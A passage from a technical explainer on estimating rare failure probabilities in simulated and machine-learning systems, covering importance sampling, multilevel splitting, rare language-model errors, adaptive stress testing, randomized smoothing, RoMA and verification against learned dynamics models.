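ESS = 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ²

where w̄ᵢ is run i's share of the total weight. The result lies between 1, if a single run has all the weight, and the number of runs, if the weights are equal. In the example with one failure region, 510 runs give about 255 failures with an effective sample size of about 84. With the second failure region added, the figure is still about 84, because none of the runs comes from the new region.

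Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula for another reason. Its derivation involves so many approximations that they doubt it measures what it is meant to. But even a perfect measure of how evenly the weights are spread would miss the second region. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives an extreme case from a related problem, training a neural network to draw samples from a known distribution. A sampler that reproduced only one of eight clusters missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size was 98% to nearly 100% of the maximum.

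Defensive mixing limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of the runs, say 10%, from the operational profile and the rest from the special proposal. The density of the mixture is then at least a tenth of g(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. The table compares this with other choices in the sensor example.

| How the engineer samples x | Runs needed, failures above 4.5 only | Runs needed, failures above 4.5 and below −4.5 |
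|---|---|---|
| Operational profile | 29 million | 15 million |
| Normal with mean 4.5 | 510 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 90% from that normal, 10% from the profile | 580 | 74 million |
| Half with mean 4.5, half with mean −4.5 | 1,120 | 510 |

An engineer who knows about both regions can cover them with 510 runs at a 10% relative standard error. One who doesn't know about the second region does far better with the defensive mixture than without it, but plain sampling would be better still.

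Of the 10,000 runs drawn from the mixture, the engineer can use only the 1,000 from the operational profile to estimate the risk from unknown regions. If none of those runs failed in an unexpected way, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the total probability of unexpected failures, nearly a thousand times the estimate of 3.4 in a million.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn the limit on the weights into a formal guarantee. Binomial intervals don't apply to weighted results, so they prove that, with probability at least 1 − β,

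p ≤ p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β) / n) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. With W = 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.0086 after 10,000 runs. It falls to 6.8 in a million only after about 12.7 million runs, so for the sensor this protection costs about as much as plain sampling.

The bound works better for more common failures. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor drone, where a million weighted runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure probability. The ordinary binomial limit from a million plain runs was 0.0143, and a reference estimate from 100 million plain runs was 0.0137. The improvement was small, and their learned map of the dangerous starting conditions missed some of the failures.

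Xu checks for missed regions by starting many searches from widely scattered points and comparing the regions they find with those the sampler visits. This takes a few percent of the computation used to train the sampler, and it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001 on targets with known answers. But if each random start has probability α of leading to a region, R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − α)ᴿ. When α is 1%, that is 72% for 32 starts and about 1 in 30,000 for 1,024. Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that nothing is missing, since two distributions can agree almost exactly at every point tested and differ greatly elsewhere. Renganathan and Booth claim that their method won't miss any failure region because its proposals are designed to keep exploring, but this holds only as the number of runs grows without limit, and they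 aim to use hundreds.

Ruling out a missed region therefore requires an assumption about the system. Arief and colleagues assume that increasing a disturbance can never turn a failure into a pass. Then if a run is safe, all milder conditions are safe too. This lets them draw a boundary that is certain to enclose every failure and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The assumption is reasonable for, say, the speed of a vehicle cutting in, but it is false for the sensor with two failure regions, where raising x from −5 to 0 turns a failure into a pass.

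### The cross-entropy method

In the sensor example, the engineer knew where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal automatically:

1. Choose a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as normal distributions with any mean. Start with the operational profile.
2. Run the model under a batch of conditions from the current proposal, and score each run by how close it came to failure. The robustness score for temporal logic formulas is one possibility.
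3. Set a threshold that the most dangerous 10% of the runs pass. If more than 10% fail outright, use failure itself as the threshold.
4. Weight the runs that pass the threshold by g(x)/q(x), and fit the next proposal to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold is failure itself. Then draw fresh runs from the final proposal and use them for importance sampling.

Step 4 selects the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal for the current threshold, as measured by cross-entropy. For normal distributions with a fixed variance, this means setting the mean to the weighted average of x. With large batches, the mean in the first sensor example moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32, then 4.70, so three rounds are enough.

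The cross-entropy method can find only the failure regions that its family of proposal distributions can represent. A single normal distribution with a fixed variance cannot cover both ends of the sensor's range. Arief and colleagues warn that the method can then miss important regions without any sign of it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal and no weights. It treats a rare failure as a series of less rare steps:

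P(failure) = P(reach level 1) · P(reach level 2, given level 1) · … · P(failure, given the last level)

The engineer estimates each factor separately:

1. Start a batch of runs under the operational profile and record how close each one comes to failure.
2. Set a level that 10% of the runs reach, and discard the others.
3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the survivors. Continue each copy from the moment it reached the level, with fresh random disturbances.
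4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher levels until at least 10% of the runs reach failure.
5. Multiply the shares together.

The sensor's failure probability of 3.4 in a million splits into five steps with a probability of 10% each and a final step of 34%. Because x is a single number with no time course, the engineer would vary the copies by small random changes that keep them above the level. If all the runs within a step were independent, a 10% relative standard error would take about 4,700 runs per step, or 28,000 in total. Importance sampling with a good proposal needs only 510, while plain sampling needs about a thousand times more than 28,000. Copies of the same survivor tend to resemble each other, so the number needed in practice is somewhat higher than 28,000.

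*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the idea to the 1950s and notes that the estimate is unbiased if the levels are fixed in advance. Versions that set the levels during the run, as above, date from the 2000s, and one of them is called subset simulation.

Splitting suits long rollouts because the engineer needs only a simulator that can save and restart a run, and a score that measures progress towards failure. The score matters as much as the proposal does in importance sampling. If the warehouse engineer scores crossings by the distance to the nearest shelf, the method will copy runs that drift towards shelves and discard those in which a forklift is approaching from behind.

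### Rare failures of language models

A language model can fail because of an unlucky question or an unlucky choice of words in its answer. Two experiments from 2026 each study one of these causes.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on varied questions from nine mathematics templates based on GSM-Symbolic, each with about 100,000 versions. Each model answered each question several times, and a wrong majority answer counted as a failure.

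The failures were concentrated on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble multiplying 35 by 43, and versions with the number 35 accounted for 81% of its failures on that template. A proposal that favours such values produces many more failures, and Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such a proposal. Failures were common enough for them to skip the intermediate thresholds and fit each new proposal directly to the failures in the last batch. They ran ten rounds and mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% uniform sampling as a defence.

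The method reduced the number of questions most for Gemini on the template with 35 × 43. With a majority vote over 16 answers, it needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. With a vote over four answers, it needed almost as many as uniform sampling, because more of the errors were random. Across the 17 combinations of model and template, with the largest number of votes and 10% uniform sampling, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold.

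Kim and colleagues had reference values for these estimates. They had stored between 16 and 40 answers to every question, so they could simulate a billion majority votes and calculate each failure rate almost exactly, at least for the stored answers. They repeated each estimate 100 times and reported savings only for settings in which at least 98 of the 99% intervals contained the reference value. They also picked the most efficient batch sizes after seeing the results. A tester without a reference value could not select settings or batch sizes this way, so the published savings are closer to a best case than to what a new user should expect.

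"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the failure rates in the experiment were mostly much higher. On one template, the estimates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a useful distinction between models that all score above 99.9%. However, the study left out combinations with too few failures to estimate reliably, where a method for rare events would be most valuable.

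Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's output. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces a chosen event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They then sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weight is a product of one such ratio for each token, or piece of a word, so small differences compound. If the copy makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the weight falls by a factor of about 117.

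They tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In most of the events, a particular token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because their probabilities can also be estimated independently. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Adding up the target token's probabilities along an ordinary output, up to the point where the token first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears. Every output contributes to this estimate, even though hardly any contain the token. For the rarest events, these independent estimates had relative standard errors of about 1%.

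The table shows results for GPT-2 Small. The target was for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given token appears within 50 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 949-fold |
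| "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order within 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words appear in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 59 times slower) |

The savings are large for very rare events, but accuracy to within a factor of ten is a loose target. It might be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to check a limit that the model only just meets. The third row shows that savings also shrank when the event could happen in more ways, because the altered copy has to cover all of them. The cross-entropy methods that Yang and colleagues tried for comparison gave no measurable saving on the 50-token events.

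Mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, can be misleading for rare events. For one token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and systematically too low, yet by mean squared error they showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling of any event in the comparison. An underestimate can be off by at most 100% of the true probability, while an overestimate can be off by any amount, so methods that miss failures tend to score better. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude.

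None of these events is a realistic safety failure, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, and there is usually no independent way to calculate the true probability of such failures. The closest evidence that Yang and colleagues cite is a separate study by Angell and others, which cut the number of samples 10- to 20-fold for harmful outputs with probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Outputs that common can still be checked against plain sampling. Of the two 2026 methods, the one by Kim and colleagues can be used by anyone who can put questions to a model, while the one that alters a copy requires access to the model's internal parameters.

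### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the program chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or another vehicle's movements. It loses points for runs that end without a failure and for unlikely disturbances, which are scored by the logarithm of their probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the highest-scoring run is the most likely failure.

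They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, to find the most likely near-collisions in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They used a second version to search for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and the older system, TCAS, handled well. They reported the results to the developers while ACAS X was still under development.

Knowing a system's most likely failure is not enough to estimate how often it fails. For example, two systems might each face ten independent disturbances with standard normal distributions. The first fails when the first disturbance exceeds 4.5. The second fails when the combined size of all ten, the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 4.5. The most likely failure has the same probability density in both systems because it lies 4.5 from zero in each. But the first system fails in about 3.4 of every million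 runs, while the second fails in 2.7% of runs, about 8,000 times as often, because many more combinations of disturbances cause it to fail.

This distinction is important for reading *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026), a trucking study by researchers from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. They tested a commercial planner, the software that decides how the truck moves, in a simulated scenario where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs of the planner, while a simple driver model widely used in research crashed in 40% of its runs.

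The researchers then tried two search methods, each with 1,000 training runs followed by 300 test runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its test runs, and a diffusion model did so in 3.1%. The diffusion model is a neural network that learned to generate dangerous noise by repeatedly retraining on the most dangerous 30% of its samples, much as the cross-entropy method does.

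Both methods deliberately chose noise that causes collisions, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The average log-probability of the noise was −2,870 for adaptive stress testing and −1,491 for the diffusion model. At face value, this is a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density, although runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. Adaptive stress testing therefore mostly found collisions that the noise model would essentially never produce, although it is meant to find likely ones. It also kept finding variations of the same pattern, and added an unnecessary rightward error before the leftward one that caused the crash.

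The collisions are still useful for debugging. The diffusion model found nine, of which Warner and colleagues judged four unavoidable given how hard the truck can brake, and attributed the other five to the planner. They also condensed 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three typical noise patterns, which caused collisions again when replayed in the same and similar scenarios.

Despite its title, the study did not weight the collisions to estimate a failure rate, and it had no reference probability to check an estimate against. The only evidence about the rate comes from the 2,000 plain runs, none of which had a collision. This gives an upper limit of about 1 in 670 with 95% confidence. The limit applies only to this scenario and this noise model, which Warner and colleagues based on the largest errors a sensor specification might allow, not on measurements from a real truck.

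## Measuring robustness to perturbed inputs

Many of the simulated failures described so far began with a slightly wrong input, such as a misleading distance reading. Engineers can study such failures directly by taking one input that a model handles correctly, changing it slightly in many ways and checking whether the answer changes. This test measures the model's behaviour around that one input, not its failure probability in use.

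### Every perturbation or nearly every one

Let x₀ be the original input, and suppose the engineer allows each of its numbers to change by at most ε. The model is worst-case robust at x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every allowed x

where f(x) is the model's answer. A single exception, called an adversarial example, breaks this condition. Probabilistic robustness is instead the share of random perturbations that leave the answer unchanged:

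P(f(x) = f(x₀)), with x drawn from a chosen distribution over the allowed inputs

Suppose the warehouse robot detects people from two distance readings, each with an error of up to 10 centimetres in either direction. The possible pairs of errors form a square 20 centimetres wide. If the detector misses a person only when the errors fall in a 2-millimetre square in one corner, the failures cover 1/10,000 of the area. The detector is 99.99% robust under uniform errors, but it is not worst-case robust. Even an attacker guessing at random would have a 95% chance of finding the corner within 30,000 tries.

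When a model has many inputs, random noise may almost never produce an adversarial example, even if one lies very close to the original. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. A crude classifier might change its answer when their total rises by more than 160ε. If each number receives independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the change in the total has a standard deviation of ε · √(3,072/3), or 32ε. The answer changes only when the total rises by more than five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. An attacker can change it by raising every number by about 5% of the permitted maximum, ε.

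### Choosing the perturbations

A change in lighting shifts all the pixel values in an image together, so the shifts don't cancel out. If every pixel value shifts by the same amount, drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, the crude classifier changes its output 47% of the time.

| Perturbation, always within ±ε | How often the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise on each number | About 1 in 3.5 million |
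| One uniform brightness shift for the whole image | 47% |
| An attacker's choice | Always |

A robustness score means little without its perturbation distribution, which ideally comes from measurements of the camera in the building where it will be used. Researchers often use uniform noise because it is simple. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) give lens scratches and communication faults as examples of natural perturbations, but their experiments add uniform noise to images. A scratch affects neighbouring pixels together, so the results may not apply to scratched lenses.

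*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimate of robustness when the distribution of disturbances is unknown. It also separates disturbances that are the same for every image, such as constant vibration or temperature drift, from those that depend on the image.

The type of perturbation matters for text too. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tested a 110-million-parameter language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It scored 97.18% when they replaced words with similar ones and 94.61% when they introduced typing errors, so the failure rate nearly doubled.

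Training can improve both kinds of robustness. In adversarial training, developers train a model on the worst perturbations they can find. *PRBench* (2025), a comparison of 13 training methods, found that this often improves probabilistic robustness as well. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation and lets the model fail on a small share of perturbations, so that it loses less accuracy on ordinary inputs. That seems a sensible trade for a camera exposed to dirt and bad weather, but an attacker will look for the perturbations on which the model still fails.

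### Rare violations in neural networks

The use of rare-event methods to measure neural network robustness goes back to Webb, Rainforth and colleagues' *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They measure how close each perturbed input comes to violating a property. For a classifier, this measure is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so a value of zero or more is a violation. They then apply multilevel splitting, which copies the inputs closest to a violation and varies the copies by small random steps.

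Some networks have no violations, so splitting would continue forever on them. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods could settle all 500 test properties, of which 172 had violations. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion samples and about three minutes per property. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling for perturbations large enough to cause frequent errors.

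For the rarest violations, there was nothing to compare the estimates with. In one experiment, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹. An estimate that small depends entirely on how well the random steps explored the space, and the chance of a hardware fault would be far larger. A reported zero does not prove that there are no violations, since the samples may have missed a narrow region. Webb and colleagues say that their measure may be the wrong one when there is a real attacker, for whom the distance to the nearest adversarial example matters more.

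In the same experiment, a network trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, became more robust to changes of 0.2, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 started to decline after about 20 rounds. Measuring robustness to only one size of change could have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee against attackers by using random noise to change the classifier. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can move the input without changing g's prediction.

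Suppose f gives answer A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. When an attacker shifts x, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. For a small shift, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of A cannot fall by much. It falls fastest if f gives A on one side of a flat boundary and another answer on the other side, and the attacker moves straight towards that boundary. After a shift of length d, the share of A is then

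Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, so g's answer cannot change within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The length of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, and no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f.

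Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
3. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p_A, with an error probability of 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, report A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

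Step 2 must use fresh copies because A may have won step 1 by luck, so its share there tends to be too high.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The table shows how the radius shrinks as fewer copies agree.

| Copies that give answer A | Lower limit for p_A | Radius | Radius if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
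| 99% | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.796 | 0.83σ | 0.21 |
| 50.2% | 0.497 | None (abstains) | None |

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, 5σ requires 24 million and 6σ requires 7 billion. Increasing σ also enlarges the radius, but too much noise makes the image unrecognisable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier at a radius of 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. The best one at a radius of 3 was correct and certified on 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

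These radii are too small to cover some everyday changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening a whole 224 × 224 colour image by two of its 255 levels is a shift of about 3.04. That exceeds the largest of those radii, although few people would notice the change. The certificate covers an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot or many pixels very slightly, but not ordinary changes in lighting.

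The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A company that certifies g and then installs the original network f has no guarantee, because f may change its answer after a much smaller shift. Using g in service requires running f on many noisy copies of every image. In the 2019 experiments, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions from within the radius by moving the image to a point where the vote is almost tied.

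The guarantee combines a theorem with a statistical estimate. The theorem covers every shift within the radius, including those an attacker would choose, so nobody has to sample attacks. But the radius depends on the estimate of p_A, and for each image that estimate has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the chance that at least one radius was too large could be as high as 39%. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

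### Splitting the problem neuron by neuron

Smoothing replaces the classifier with a new one. To bound the probability that an existing network gives the right answer under random noise, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, divide the problem into easier cases. Their method exploits a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. Once it is settled which of the two every neuron does, the network is just a linear function. The method has three steps:

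1. Enclose the network between two linear functions, one below it and one above. Use them to calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a right answer.
2. If the limits do not settle whether the network meets the requirement, pick a neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is not. Calculate new limits for each case.
3. Add up the limits over all cases. Keep splitting the case with the widest gap until the total lower limit reaches the required probability or the total upper limit falls below it.

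Each split also divides the input space along the boundary where that neuron switches on. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the procedure always gives the correct answer for ReLU networks if it calculates the probabilities exactly and runs for long enough.

Each problem had a two-minute time limit. On the hardest image classifier tested for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, the better version of BaB-prob settled 33% of the problems. PROVEN, an earlier method that uses linear bounds without splitting, settled 3%, and a method that divides the input space directly settled none. Dividing the input space can work better when a network has few inputs. On aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs, that method settled 92% of the problems, compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

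Calculating the probabilities exactly was slow, so the experiments estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. The published verdicts are therefore statistical, with a stated confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. The true confidence is somewhat lower, because the algorithm checks its estimates after every split and stops when they look good enough.

The tests also required only 95% robustness, which an engineer could establish with the same confidence by running the network on about 180 noisy inputs without a failure. The experiments are good evidence that BaB-prob handles larger networks than earlier methods of its kind, but not that it is preferable to plain sampling. It would be preferable only if an engineer needed exact probabilities, or if the limit on failures were so strict that plain sampling became too slow.

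### RoMA and the shape of the scores

RoMA, Levy and Katz's method, tries to estimate rare failures from only about 1,000 samples by assuming that the model's scores follow a known curve:

1. Make 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which raises them to a power chosen to make them more nearly normal, and test again. If they fail again, give no result.
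4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the score would exceed a threshold, such as 60%.

In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 and the threshold of 0.6 was 1.74 standard deviations above that average, which gave a robustness of 95.9%. By this definition, a wrong answer with less than 60% confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low, so the threshold makes sense only for systems that give such a warning.

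The assumption of a normal distribution often fails. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of images in one experiment and 82% of queries in another. The images without a result may well be less robust than those with one.

Passing the test doesn't show that the normal curve is accurate in the tail beyond the threshold, which determines the estimated failure rate. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 perturbations causes a confident mistake, while all other scores follow a normal curve exactly, with the threshold five standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 1,000 will contain none of these mistakes about 90% of the time. The scores then look normal, and RoMA gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3.5 million, roughly 350 times too low. No test of the sampled scores can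 detect this problem, because the sample doesn't include the inputs that cause the mistakes.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks, and the results differed by no more than one percentage point. But the true failure rates ranged from about 11% to 95%, so the comparison doesn't test RoMA on rare failures, which are the reason for using it. At the tested rates, counting failures among 1,000 random inputs has a standard error of only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points and needs no assumption about the curve.

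They also found that normality depends on the perturbation. When they replaced words in film reviews, the scores were normal for 75% to 82% of sentences, depending on the version of the model. With typing errors, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate for the better model was still close to the exact value (94.44% compared with 94.61%), but failures were common here too.

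### From one image to a category

gRoMA extends the method from single images to whole categories. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and averaged the results. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the chance that an average was wrong by more than five percentage points, and reported that it was below 0.16% in every category.

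This calculation is seriously flawed because it uses a range that may not contain every score. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that is certain to contain them all, which for a probability is 0 to 1. With that range and 100 images, the formula gives a limit of 2 · exp(−0.5), or about 1.2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The published figures are much smaller because the researchers used a range of five standard deviations on either side of the average, which they justified by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

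Levy and Katz's earlier results make that assumption doubtful. In their experiment with a different network, the scores for aeroplanes averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A normal distribution with those values would put about 43% of the scores above 100%, which is impossible. The real distribution probably has many scores near 100% and a few very low ones, which a sample of 100 images can easily miss.

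Even a valid margin of five points would be far too wide to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The aeroplane images were also all of one type, the Airbus A320-200, so the high score is weak evidence of robustness for other aircraft. gRoMA skips any image that the network already gets wrong. This network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, more than ten times the failure rate that gRoMA reported for any category. An operator who cares about the overall failure probability has to count these errors as well as those caused by added noise.

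### A proposed safety certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl proposed RoMA and gRoMA as tools for regulators. They argue that the European Union's AI Act and similar rules require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe but don't define acceptable safety numerically or specify how to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations. The developer would then have to use RoMA and gRoMA to show that an upper limit on the system's failure rate does not exceed the acceptable probability.

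The division of labour is the strongest part of the proposal, because it stops developers from choosing their own limit after seeing the results. But if the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of perturbations until they are, and requiring the certificate to flag whatever this leaves out. Even so, the range would then depend partly on where the method works, and the excluded conditions could be the dangerous ones.

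Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise according to how often each occurs, but report no measurements. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the system never failed. The zero-failure formula would still require 4.6 billion independent trials.

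The limit is also per hour, while RoMA measures failures per perturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Unless the developer could show that the car recovers from a single misread image, the limit per image would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic failure region and lead to an unsafe system being certified. They also accept that the certificate becomes invalid if conditions in use differ materially from those tested. But their two-stage procedure does not depend on RoMA, so a regulator could keep the public limit and accept direct counts of failures as evidence, which would at least make it obvious when a limit is too strict to test.

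## Verifying against a learned model of the environment

A simulated test needs equations for how the robot and its surroundings move. Engineers often lack reliable equations, so they fit a model to recorded motion and verify the controller against that model. The model may be wrong, so the verification has to allow for its errors as well as for chance.

### Randomness and ignorance

A warehouse crossing depends on both chance events and unknown fixed facts, such as the state of the floor. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, expresses ignorance as a range of probabilities. For example, a delivery drone covers 45, 50 or 55 km in half an hour, depending on whether the wind is strong, medium or weak. If each wind strength has a probability of 1/3, the drone covers an average of 100 km in an hour. If the operator knows only that strong wind has a probability between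 0.2 and 0.5, and weak wind between 0.15 and 0.4, the average could be as low as 96.5 km. More weather records would narrow these ranges but would not make the wind less random.

Simulating only the best-fitting model leaves out the uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose the warehouse robot must stop in front of an obstacle once per crossing, and its stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 3 cm. (The robot's figures are again illustrative.) The engineer measures nine stops and sets the brakes so that the estimated average stop is 10 cm short of the obstacle. In the best-fitting model, the robot collides in 1 of 2,330 crossings, and a million simulated crossings would estimate that rate to within about 10%.

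But the average of nine stops has a standard error of 1 cm. If the true average stopping distance is only 0.73 cm longer than the estimate, the robot exceeds its collision limit of 1 in 1,000. With a flat prior on the average, the probability of this is 23%. Averaging the collision rate over all the plausible stopping distances gives 1 in 1,280, which is still below the limit. Running more simulations would not reduce the 23%, but measuring more stops would. If 36 stops gave the same estimate, the probability would be 7%, and with 100 stops it would be below 1%.

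Salamati, Soudjani and Zamani (2020), in *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, build this distinction into their definition of confidence:

confidence = ∫ f(θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, and p(θ | data) is their posterior. The function f(θ) is 1 if a system with those parameters satisfies the property often enough and 0 otherwise. For the stopping robot, the confidence is 77%.

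### Distributions over possible dynamics

The robot's average stopping distance is a single unknown number, but in most systems the whole function that maps the current state and action to the next state is unknown. Researchers mainly use two kinds of model to put a probability distribution over such functions.

A Gaussian process treats the law of motion as a random function. The engineer chooses a kernel κ(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two states x and x′ are correlated. Suppose the function has a variance of 1 everywhere before any data, and the engineer then measures the value y at state x₁ with noise variance s². At any other state x, the posterior has

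mean = κ(x, x₁) · y / (1 + s²)

variance = 1 − κ(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

With s² = 0.01, the variance falls to 0.2 at a state whose correlation with x₁ is 0.9, but only to 0.99 where the correlation is 0.1. The model therefore has wide error bars far from any data. With many measurements, the same calculation uses a matrix of all their correlations.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Drawing a value for every weight gives a network that is one candidate for the law of motion. The candidates tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples a collection of networks, while variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights, which is usually faster but less accurate.

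### From a fitted model to a range of probabilities

An engineer could draw candidate laws of motion and simulate each one. To get guarantees that cover every starting state, researchers more often replace the continuous system with a finite one. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, do it as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to recorded transitions.
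2. Bound its error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β · σ(x) of the prediction at every state x, where σ(x) is the model's standard deviation there. The multiplier β grows as δ shrinks.
3. Divide the state space into cells, and treat everything outside it as one more cell, which the system can never leave.
4. Give each transition between cells a range of probabilities. Calculate where the model sends all the states in the first cell, and allow for the error. If they all land inside the second cell, the lower limit is the probability that the error bound holds. If none can reach it, the upper limit is 1 minus that probability. If the predictions only partly overlap the second cell, the range is 0 to 1.
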